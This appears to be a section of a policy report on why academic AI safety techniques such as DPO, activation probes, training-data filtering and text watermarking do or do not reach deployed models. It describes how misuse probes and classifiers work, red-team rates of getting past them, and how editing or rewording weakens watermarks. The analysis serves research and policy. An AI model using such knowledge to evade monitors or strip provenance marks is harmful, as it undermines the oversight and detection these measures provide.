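Finally, a technique has to survive when the developer replaces the model or changes how it builds its systems, and when attackers change their methods. A filter may need only some new examples, while a monitor tuned to one model's activations may need to be rebuilt. A technique that disappears hasn't always failed, since a developer might drop it because the new model no longer has the fault it corrected.

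### The developer's decision

A developer that considers only its own interests will adopt a technique if

A + L + R + U > I + N(c + w)

The left side is the private benefit over the life of one model:

- A is what the developer saves because people abuse its service less.
- L is the reduction in its expected legal costs.
- R is the reduction in expected harm to its reputation.
- U is the value of any gain in usefulness. If the model loses capability, U is negative.

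The right side is the cost of the technique, where I is the cost of integrating it and N is the number of requests the model handles. For each request, c is the average cost of extra computing and delay, and w is the average cost of wrongly refusing people.

Suppose a filter would prevent $100 million of harm, mostly fraud against people who have never used the model. Only $12 million of that would have fallen on the developer, as abuse, legal costs and bad publicity. The model handles 10 billion requests. Integrating the filter costs $3 million, and the extra computing costs 0.05 cents per request. The filter wrongly refuses one request in 1,000, and each wrong refusal costs the developer $1 in lost business and the user $1. An improved version would wrongly refuse only one in 4,000.

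| | Original filter | Improved filter |
|---|---|---|
| Private benefit | $12 million | $12 million |
| Integration | $3 million | $3 million |
| Extra computing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Developer's loss from wrong refusals | $10 million | $2.5 million |
| Net result for the developer | −$6 million | +$1.5 million |
| Net result for society | +$72 million | +$87 million |

The developer rejects the original filter even though it would do a great deal of good. The developer would adopt the improved version, but might not pay to develop it. If the research costs $500,000 and has a one in five chance of success, the developer's expected gain is only $300,000, while society's is more than $17 million. A modest grant to the inventors would be an excellent use of public money because of this difference between private and social value, which also stalls projects in Ford and colleagues' model.

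A grant wouldn't help if the private benefit were only $2 million, because even a filter that never refused anyone wrongly would cost $8 million to install and run. Something would have to raise the private benefit, such as a law that made the developer pay for more of the harm.

The usefulness term can matter more than all the others. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers first developed it for safety, but it also made models more helpful, so a developer could profit from it without caring about safety. Limits on a model's abilities tend to make it less useful. Bengio and colleagues observe that strong coding skills are valuable to customers but can also help people carry out cyberattacks.

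Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, then judged how reputation, regulation and usefulness would affect each line of work. They thought three areas might progress slowly without outside help: models deliberately built to misbehave for study (known as model organisms), risks from interactions between AI systems, and systems that are safe by design. Part of this forecast now looks wrong, because Anthropic lists model organisms among the subjects its fellows study.

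Law has so far added little to the benefit side. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing severe risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. A single fine of that size would not close the $6 million gap in the example, and a developer that never promised to use the filter might not risk a fine.

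### The case for a shortage of money

The valley model plausibly describes the work between publication and adoption. That work can be expensive, the inventor cannot charge for the result, and the developer may gain too little to pay for it. Researchers then depend on grants and whatever computing their universities can provide.

Academic researchers have little computing power. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which most AI models run, at a time. About 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud computing. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025) estimates that university computing clusters grow by 18% a year and industrial ones by 78%. At those rates, the gap would widen nearly eightfold in five years. Epoch AI calculates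 that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

Grants have also become harder to win. Allen and Taufer report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new awards in the 2025 financial year, and that its success rate fell from 26% to 19%. These figures cover all of science, but specialised safety funds can turn away an even larger share. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project funds research on making AI systems act as people intend. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the project received more than 800 applications in its first round and supported 60, or less than 8%. At the project's launch, the UK government quoted the institute's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, calling alignment one of the "most urgent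 and under-resourced challenges of our time".

Many of the rejected applications may have been weak. The good projects that lacked money are most likely among the about 41 that reached the Alignment Project's shortlist of 101 but were not funded. The institute had already checked that these were relevant and feasible, and had helped the applicants improve their plans.

Other evidence suggests that computing limits academics less than the raw figures imply. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 6,517 papers on large general-purpose models and surveyed 229 first authors. Papers that used more computing tended to get more citations, but Hao and colleagues found no strong link between the amount of computing and whether the authors worked in universities or industry. However, a sample of published papers leaves out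 experiments that researchers abandoned or never began for lack of GPUs. It also provides little evidence about replication at frontier scale, which few academics can attempt.

Universities also produce enough papers. Strauss and colleagues collected 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from January 2020 to March 2025. Six American universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington) produced 795 of them, and five companies produced 383. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Across all research on generative AI, company papers averaged 78 citations and university papers averaged 22.

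Citation counts don't measure adoption, and a paper from the maker of a famous chatbot will attract attention whatever its merits. Strauss and colleagues did not measure originality either, and they say that in many areas universities establish the basic ideas that companies then refine. But the figures do show that developers have large and influential safety research programmes of their own. An academic technique therefore has to compete with methods from the developer's own researchers, who can already test on the newest model and know the engineers who run it. This competition is closer to the Darwinian Sea than to the empty Valley of Death.

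Universities are at a disadvantage partly because they lack information about how AI systems are used. Only 6% of the university papers on generative AI and 4% of the company papers dealt with what Strauss and colleagues considered high-risk areas of use, such as medicine, finance and misinformation. After adjusting for shared authorship, universities published 53 papers on misinformation and the companies published 8. But the companies hold the usage logs and incident reports that would show how often these problems occur, and more GPUs would not give academics access to these records.

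### What the main programmes provide

Several programmes now try to help outside researchers, and they address different shortages.

| Programme | Shortage it relieves | What a researcher may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Research money, computing and expert advice | Internal access to a frontier system |
| AI Safety Fund | Research money, mostly for tests and monitoring | Computing, internal access and a champion |
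| Developers' fellowships | Living costs, computing and contacts inside the company | Internal access |
| Developers' access schemes | The cost of using a model | Permission from the university, weights and usage records |
| National AI Research Resource | Computing | The weights of closed models |

The Alignment Project offers the broadest support. Its grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025) reports that it had £5 million of Amazon cloud credits for large experiments. Researchers can also get advice from the institute's staff, and venture capital if they want to start a company. The project's total funding of £27 million includes £5.6 million from OpenAI.

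The project's timing is less helpful. It opened in July 2025 and announced its first awards about seven months later, a long wait when a new model may arrive in the meantime. The institute then promised another round for the summer of 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now says applications are closed and a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. A team that needs several years to take a technique from a small model to a large one can't count on the same funder throughout.

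The AI Safety Fund is smaller, at a little over $10 million. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set it up with several philanthropists in 2023, and their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, now runs it. The Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Most of the projects test what models can do or monitor what they are doing, and four of the recipients are universities. The Forum plans to spend the rest on narrow projects aimed at urgent bottlenecks.

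Fellowships come closest to supplying a champion. Anthropic pays its fellows $3,850 a week, plus about $15,000 a month for computing, and more than 35% of past fellows have gone on to work there full-time. But Anthropic says its fellows mainly use open models and public interfaces. OpenAI started a similar fellowship with mentors, computing and credits for its models, but said fellows would have no access to its internal systems (OpenAI, 2026). A fellow who wants to test a technique on a frontier model's internals probably has to persuade a mentor to do it, or get hired.

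An award from an access scheme may not be enough for a researcher to start work. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten such schemes, including credits from OpenAI and Anthropic and computing from the National AI Research Resource, a US government programme. In eight or nine of the ten, the public terms did not make clear that a researcher could begin the intended work without further action by the university. Lavinda had won 25 places on one company's scientific plan, but the university required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after requesting that review, Lavinda had received only an automatic ticket. More credits would not have shortened the wait, though one researcher's short wait doesn't show how common such delays are.

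Developers also decide who may use their strongest models. By June 2026, after two months of lobbying by organisations that wanted access, Anthropic had given more than 200 companies and governments access to Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. At first, the public version, Fable 5, switched to the older model without telling users when they appeared to be training a smaller model on its answers. A researcher who sent thousands of test questions might have triggered this switch and measured the wrong model.

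These programmes all help researchers produce and test ideas, but none advertises a commitment from a developer to try a technique that works. Such a commitment would be the closest equivalent to the likely customer that helped firms in the Air Force's open competitions.

### Methods that developers already have

A shortage of research money cannot explain why a company leaves out a safeguard that already exists. In May 2026, more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 13 countries met in Singapore to set priorities for AI safety research. They agreed that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and added that better methods would not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability to make developers adopt them.

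This is expert opinion, and the group did not estimate the number of preventable incidents. The opinion deserves some weight because people who attend a research conference usually have reason to ask for more research, and because staff from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contributed. It also fits the inequality, since a well-understood method can still cost a developer more than it saves.

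Stelling and colleagues found a similar pattern in what companies promise. They scored the safety frameworks of 12 developers against 65 criteria drawn partly from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. A company that adopted the strongest commitment from any of the 12 on each criterion would score 54%. The scores cover only written promises, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Even so, companies don't need a scientific breakthrough to copy a rival's published commitment, and most had not done so.

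The balance differs by danger. For sexual images of children and fake nude pictures of real people, the experts in Singapore thought the science was fairly mature. The main challenges were agreeing on standards, getting companies to adopt the tools, and making safeguards that users can't strip out. For some more severe risks, they thought current science was inadequate and called for more public and private research funding.

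## Academic techniques that reached deployed models

Three ideas with roots in academic research have documented uses in deployed AI models. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on people's choices between answers. Activation probes check a model's internal state for signs of misuse. Data filtering removes dangerous text before a model can learn from it. All three succeeded, so we can't use them to estimate how many good techniques failed for lack of money, but they do show who paid for the difficult step from research to use, and why.

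### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and four colleagues at Stanford wrote *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) to simplify reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the usual version, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer they will prefer. The main model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning pushes the main model towards higher scores. A penalty keeps the main model close to its starting version, called the reference model, because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike the text it learned from. The process is often unstable, and it uses a lot of compute because the main model has to keep generating text during training.

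Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither the reward model nor the reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the reinforcement learning step has a known best solution. For a prompt x, the ideal model gives an answer y the probability

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the reference model, r is the reward, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so computing it is impractical. But the equation can be rearranged to give the reward:

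r(x,y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

A standard model of preferences, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people's choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels out. The loss, which training tries to reduce, is then

L = −log σ( β [ log(π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ] )

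The model in training is π_θ, the preferred answer is y_w, the rejected one is y_l, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). The difference between the two log-ratios in the square brackets measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer since training began. The table shows the loss when β is 0.1.

| Difference in log-ratios | What has happened since the start | Loss | Weight of this pair in the next update |
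|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | The model has moved towards the rejected answer | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 | Nothing | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | The model has moved towards the preferred answer | 0.47 | 0.38 |

A difference of 5 means the odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one have risen about 148-fold. For example, the preferred answer might be 20 times as likely as before and the rejected one about a seventh as likely. The weights make the model learn most from the pairs it still gets wrong. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without the weights could make the model degenerate.

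The original tests of DPO used models with up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is small compared with deployed systems. DPO matched or beat the older method at controlling the sentiment of text, summarising and holding short dialogues.

Developers adopted DPO quickly. In December 2023, seven months after the paper appeared, the French company Mistral AI announced that it had used DPO to train the chat version of its Mixtral model. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) is a more important case because it describes using DPO on models with up to 405 billion parameters, nearly 70 times as many as the largest model in the Stanford tests. Meta also tried the usual reinforcement learning algorithm, and reported that DPO needed less computation at large scale and performed better, especially at following instructions.

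Meta had to adapt the method. It left formatting markers out of the loss because including them could make the model repeat itself or stop abruptly. It also added a term that rewards the model for keeping the preferred answer likely, because the original loss can widen the gap in likelihood between the preferred and rejected answers even while both become less likely. Meta still trained a reward model to select good answers for an earlier step, so it avoided only part of the work the older method required.

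DPO doesn't seem to have needed a champion to reach these companies, because its loss function fits on one line and any team that already trained models on human preferences had the data and software to try it. A lack of outside money doesn't seem to have held it back either. The Stanford team could show that the method worked on small models, and Meta had a good reason to pay for the large trial because DPO might make an existing process cheaper. Watermarking, by contrast, mostly helps people other than the developer and its customers.

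By 2025 DPO had a large literature. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) attributes its popularity mainly to its being much simpler to implement and more stable to train than the older method. But its role in the largest models was already changing. When Meta described Llama 4 in April 2025, it said it had used a light round of DPO after a stage of reinforcement learning, and that too much DPO beforehand could limit what the model learned in that stage. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues still described reinforcement learning from human feedback as well established.

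It is harder to say how much the leading closed developers use DPO in 2026. The account of training in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on the new models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, mentions post-training and fine-tuning but names no algorithm. Anthropic may use DPO, a descendant of it or neither.

### Is it a safety technique?

Whether DPO makes a model safer depends on the preference data the developer uses, because nothing in the DPO loss refers to harm. If the preferred answers are polite refusals to help with a crime, the model learns to refuse, but if someone swaps the labels, the same loss trains it to help.

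Meta used DPO for safety in Llama 3. The preference data included hostile and borderline prompts, so that the model would learn to refuse hostile ones without refusing too many borderline ones. By the definition used so far, DPO was a safety technique in that part of the training. But Meta could have used the same examples with the older method, so DPO itself improved safety by at most the difference between the two methods, which may be small.

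DPO probably spread because it made models cheaper to train and more useful. Cheaper preference training might also have led some smaller developers to do safety training they would otherwise have skipped, though that would be difficult to measure. DPO is good evidence that a university idea can reach very large models within about a year, but much weaker evidence about the prospects of a technique whose only benefit is preventing harm to strangers.

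### Activation probes

Probes took much longer to reach deployed systems. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced them as a way to see what happens inside a neural network. The work was done at the University of Montreal with public research funding. A neural network processes its input in layers, each with its own activations. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those activations without changing the network.

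In its simplest form, a probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. They tested probes on image classifiers, including ResNet-50, and found that the correct label was easier to read from deeper layers. The probe's error rate fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last.

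Early researchers on probes wanted to diagnose faulty networks, not detect misuse, but they noted that a probe could look for something other than the labels the network had learned. A developer can train a probe on examples of dangerous and harmless requests, then use it to check whether a chatbot's activations contain signs of a dangerous request.

Developers had little reason to do this until they had capable chatbots and were paying for expensive safeguards. Anthropic's first full safeguard system used separate language models to read users' questions and the chatbot's answers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that this system added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations.

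A probe needs almost no extra computation because the chatbot has already computed the activations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with Google's open Gemma models. A probe on every layer of the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 calculations per token, or small piece of text. Running the 4-billion-parameter version as a separate filter needs about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many.

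### What Google DeepMind and Anthropic had to add

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of adoption. The team developed probes at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings shaped the probes that Google then deployed in public versions of Gemini.

They measured accuracy with a weighted error rate, in which wrongly flagging ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as missing an attack.

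| Method | Weighted error |
|---|---|
| Simple linear probe | 6.18% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a filter | 3.71% |
| Probe selected for further tests | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro as a filter | 2.21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a filter | 2.04% |

The selected probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models. By these figures, the two larger models were slightly more accurate than the probe, although according to a caption in the paper the probe was more accurate. When the probe classified the clear cases and the uncertain 8% went to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with either method alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

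The simple probe did much worse than the selected one, largely because it averaged its scores over the whole input. In a very long prompt, a short dangerous request could have little effect on that average. Training a probe on long prompts was 22 times as expensive, so Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that pick out the most suspicious short stretch of text. These worked on long prompts after training only on short ones. The researchers also had AlphaEvolve, an AI system, generate and test about 2,500 designs, and it found similar solutions.

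Few universities could have done this work, because it required access to Gemini's activations, samples of real user traffic with personal details removed, and attack prompts labelled by security experts. Kramár and colleagues also thank 15 people from a Google team for work on adding probes to the deployed product. The probe took little compute to run, but preparing it for use took a lot of skilled labour.

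Researchers probably brought some of the knowledge with them. The selected design included an attention probe, which learns which parts of the text to weight most heavily. While he was at MIT, Joshua Engels, the paper's second author, co-wrote the 2025 study that introduced this probe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was another co-author. This fits the observation by Strauss and colleagues that researchers often move between universities and companies.

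Anthropic reached a similar design through its own experiments. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that simple probes could match a separate classifier 2% the size of the guarded model. They had not yet tested the probes against people trying to fool them, and warned that the results might not hold up.

Anthropic did run that kind of test on the 2026 system. In this system, a probe screens every conversation and passes the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to a language model trained as a classifier. The final decision combines both scores. Anthropic compared the system with three others that had no probes, and paid outsiders to look for ways past each system.

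| System | Computing cost, with the previous generation as 100 | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads questions and answers together | 150 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| A small classifier followed by a larger one | 27.8 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| A probe followed by a classifier | 3.5 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

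The cost saving is very large. The security improvement is less certain, because testers found one serious weakness in the probe system in about 198,000 attempts, and at the rate of the two systems above it they would have found only one or two in the same number of attempts.

Anthropic may also have overstated the fall in wrong refusals. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, its post announcing the system, reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%. The 0.38% figure comes from the 2025 sample, where it amounts to about 19 conversations. The newer version of the old system refused only 0.073% of traffic, which makes the drop about a third. Two of the systems without probes refused less traffic than the system with probes.

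It is also unclear whether the one-month trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts as adoption. The post calls it a deployment, but Cunningham and colleagues call it a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system evaluates real traffic without acting on the results. *Section 3*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, is better evidence of real use. According to the summary, Anthropic relies on probes to monitor the model for cyber misuse.

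Probes lacked a use rather than funding, so the ten years between Alain and Bengio's paper and these accounts are not evidence of a decade in the valley of death. The original experiments were modest, and more money in 2017 would not have created a chatbot that needed probes. Once developers were paying for full-size filters, a probe could reduce both the computing cost and the wrong refusals in the adoption inequality, and Google and Anthropic paid for the development themselves.

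Ideas now also travel from the companies to other researchers. *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026) cites Google DeepMind's probes among recent production monitors. It builds on a 2025 study by Tillman and Mossing, which showed that adding an instruction describing the task helps a probe with unfamiliar kinds of input. The new paper examines whether this benefit comes from the request to classify the message or from the particular criterion the instruction names.

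### Filtering hazardous text

A probe is used to detect people trying to extract dangerous knowledge from a model, while filtering the training data is meant to keep the model from acquiring that knowledge. The best public test of filtering is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the non-profit research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford.

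Keeping dangerous material out of training data is meant to protect open-weight models. A company can add a probe or filter to a model it runs itself, but anyone who downloads a model can remove these safeguards. They can also retrain the model, which often undoes its training to refuse. If the model never learned the dangerous material, retraining has less to bring back.

The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms associated with biological weapons, using a list that a language model had compiled from 24,453 scientific papers. More than 90% of documents contained too few of these terms to need further review. A small classifier, trained on nearly 200,000 examples, could then select which of the rest to remove. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search had flagged, about 8% of the total.

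They then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. To measure dangerous knowledge safely, they used questions about related but harmless biology. On the usual version of this test, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone.

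The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one on the dangerous topics and about as well on everything else. They still did much worse on those topics after 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards, added after the main training, had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information supplied in its prompt. Filtering also seems to work better on specialised knowledge than on bad behaviour such as insults, perhaps because a model needs to have read a particular fact to know it but can produce insults after little exposure to them in training. The results also come from multiple-choice tests of a model smaller than frontier systems, so they may not carry over to those systems.

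The computing needed to run the filter is unlikely to deter a large developer, since it was less than 1% of the computing used to train the model. The share would be even smaller for a larger model trained on the same text, because the computing needed for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computing needed for training also depends on the size of the model.

A lack of money did limit the researchers, though. They stopped training their models early for logistical and financial reasons, which left the models weaker than others of their size. The cloud company CoreWeave donated the GPUs for developing the filters, a fellowship partly supported O'Brien, and a British supercomputer ran the retraining experiments. The researchers could also reuse a collection of papers and test questions that had cost another team more than $200,000. The study might not have happened without this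 help, so this technique comes closest of the three to fitting the valley model. But the shortage came while the researchers were still showing that filtering works, and the model describes a shortage at a later stage.

### The developers were already filtering

OpenAI reported filtering training data before *Deep Ignorance* was published, so the dates don't support another story of transfer, in which academics prove that filtering works and companies then adopt it. OpenAI said in its GPT-4o system card, published in August 2024, that it had filtered the training data for information hazards, including material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Deep Ignorance* came out a year later, in the same month that OpenAI released two open-weight models and said it had reused the GPT-4o filters to remove hazardous biological knowledge from their training data.

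O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that several developers had mentioned filtering harmful content, but add that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they checked the results. This leaves at least three possible origins for the method. The companies may have invented it themselves, since they already filtered text for quality and a filter for weapons content is an obvious extension. They may have taken it from older academic work on harmful training data. Or the idea may have passed back and forth in conversation until nobody could say where it began.

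Such conversations certainly take place. O'Brien and colleagues thank Arthur Conmy, who proposed Google DeepMind's project on probes, for helpful discussions. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic thank Robert Kirk and Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, who both co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*. These acknowledgments show that people at the companies and the institute knew each other's work, but not that anyone passed on a filtering method.

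Later documents also leave this unclear. Anthropic says it used "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification" when training Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Deduplication removes repeated text. Classification could equally mean removing documents about weapons or removing spam. Anthropic also judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. If Anthropic did filter out dangerous biology, it did not remove enough to prevent this.

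A closed developer may have a commercial reason to prefer probes. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards, and Anthropic relaxes some of them for biologists it has vetted. This would be harder if the model lacked the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest letting trusted users' models look up the missing material in a separate database. More precise filters would also help. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes work in which removing individual tokens gave better results than removing whole documents.

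### When a developer's technique counts as academic

Attribution matters because the case for funding academic safety research depends partly on how often companies use it. The record will look much better than it is if every published idea that resembles a company's practice counts as a success, and worse than it is if only ideas with a documented influence on a company count.

The order of events is the easiest thing to check. DPO and probes were public before developers described using them, while OpenAI's filtering was public before *Deep Ignorance*. But coming first is weak evidence of influence when several teams face the same problem, so it helps to look for a borrowed detail that another team would be unlikely to invent independently. Meta used the Stanford loss and named its source, and Google DeepMind adapted particular probe designs and cited the researchers who introduced them.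 But a word search followed by a classifier is so common that finding one inside a company would be little evidence of borrowing.

Even a company's own account can leave a technique's origin unclear. In its public post, Anthropic says that its probes build on "our interpretability research", meaning its work on how models represent information. In the technical paper, Cunningham and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio and several later studies by other groups. Both descriptions can be true, but a customer who reads only the post would think the idea was Anthropic's, and someone who counts citations might credit the Montreal researchers with years of engineering they had no part in.

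It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the academic work. Developers might eventually have found a simpler way to train on preferences, but the Stanford derivation probably saved them time. Linear classifiers are much older than the neural networks behind chatbots, so somebody else would very likely have attached one to a chatbot, though perhaps with less idea of where to look. It is fairly clear that OpenAI would have used filtering anyway, because it was already doing so.

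*Deep Ignorance* may still have changed what developers do. It gave them public evidence that filtering can withstand retraining, along with code and models for checking their own methods. A company that had filtered lightly as a precaution might now filter more, or one that had never filtered might start. Either change would be an effect of academic research on deployed models, but a system card that says only that the developer filtered its data would not show it.

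## Academic techniques that stalled or spread unevenly

A safety technique can fail to reach deployed models for at least four reasons, and the valley of death model covers only one of them, a lack of resources.

| Cause of failure | What goes wrong | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of resources | The technique would probably work, but nobody can afford to test or install it | Grants, computing, engineers' time |
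| Technical weakness | The technique doesn't do its job well enough, even in the laboratory | Further research |
| Poor fit with the system | The technique works, but on a different kind of system, or only alongside things that don't exist yet | A redesign, or shared infrastructure |
| Low private value | The technique works and fits, but the developer would lose by using it | A law, or pressure from customers |

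Text watermarking spread unevenly among frontier developers, while machine unlearning and certified robustness seem to have stalled. All three are well known and heavily studied in academia, so they are probably not typical of techniques that fail.

### Text watermarking

A text watermark is a pattern in a model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a computer can detect. It could help a teacher recognise an essay written by a chatbot, or a website recognise fake reviews. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) describes the best-known academic scheme.

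To choose each token, a language model scores every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. In the watermarked version, a random number generator uses the preceding tokens to put a fraction γ of the vocabulary on a "green list", and the software adds a bonus, δ, to the score of every green token. If two tokens each have a 50% probability and only one is green, a bonus of 2 raises the green token's probability to 88%. If a token that isn't green has a 99.9% probability, the same bonus leaves it with at least 99.3%. Most of the watermark signal therefore comes from places where several tokens are plausible.

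Anyone who can reproduce the green lists can check a text without having the model. A follow-up study, *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), gives the detection score as

z = (g − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

where T is the number of tokens in the text and g is the number of green ones. Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and a text of 200 tokens contains 130 green ones. Chance alone would give about 100, so

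z = (130 − 100) / √(0.5 × 0.5 × 200) ≈ 4.2

Text without the watermark would score this high only about once in 90,000 times.

Editing weakens the signal disproportionately. If each green list depends on the previous token, replacing one token spoils two tests, because it also changes the list for the next token. If an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random, about 56% of the tests survive. The surplus of green tokens falls from 30 to about 17, and z falls to 2.4, a score that about one in 120 ordinary texts would reach by chance.

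The green-list scheme also changes what the model tends to write, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured a trade-off between watermark strength and text quality. Newer schemes avoid this by leaving the model's word probabilities unchanged. They choose between words using numbers calculated from a secret key and the preceding text instead of random numbers, as Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca* explains. Anthropic traces these methods to a 2022 proposal by Scott Aaronson, a University of Texas computer scientist who was then on leave to work at OpenAI. The watermarks in the largest chatbots therefore draw more on Aaronson's line of work than on green lists.

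### Google's choice and OpenAI's

Google has watermarked text from Gemini since 2024, according to Every's *How Claude’s Text Watermarks Work*. Its method, SynthID-Text, belongs to the newer family. Google DeepMind tested it by showing some Gemini users watermarked answers and comparing their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with those for the ordinary model. Across nearly 20 million answers, the ratings did not differ significantly. In a separate study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality either.

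Few academics could have carried out this replication at frontier scale. It shows that users didn't notice a loss of quality, but it doesn't show whether they would keep using a chatbot if they knew other people could identify its text.

OpenAI was worried about this. In August 2024, The Verge's *OpenAI won’t watermark ChatGPT text because its users could get caught* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's watermark and detector had been ready for about a year. Staff disagreed about releasing them. Some thought it was the responsible thing to do, but some ChatGPT users had said they would use the product less.

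OpenAI publicly gave other reasons, saying that people could defeat the watermark by having another model reword the text, and that a detector might stigmatise people who use AI to write in a second language. Both concerns are reasonable, and later tests supported the first. But they also apply to Google, which still went ahead with watermarking.

Both companies could easily afford a watermark. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) reports a negligible effect on speed and no extra token costs, so the integration and computing costs in the inequality for a developer's decision are small. But most of the benefit goes to teachers, readers and other people who aren't the developer's customers, while a user who wants to hide the source of a text can switch to a rival. Usefulness (U) therefore becomes negative even though the text is just as good.

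Money can't explain why the two companies chose differently, but the comparison doesn't show exactly what does. Google may have had fewer users who would mind a watermark, or less to lose if they left, since it earns most of its revenue elsewhere. Its watermark may also have been better than OpenAI's at the time. OpenAI did not object to watermarks in general. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company began adding SynthID watermarks, which use Google's technology, to its images.

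### What the European law changed

Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video so that a machine can recognise them. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems. An amending regulation gave companies four more months for systems already on the European market (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*).

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, compared with $1 million per violation under California's SB 53. The law also reduces the commercial risk of being the first company to add watermarks, because European users who dislike them can't avoid them by switching to another company that obeys the law.

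Anthropic announced in August 2026 that new Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and that it was working on adding it to older ones. It said it was doing this to comply with the Act. It applied the watermark worldwide because it had no durable way to limit it to one region.

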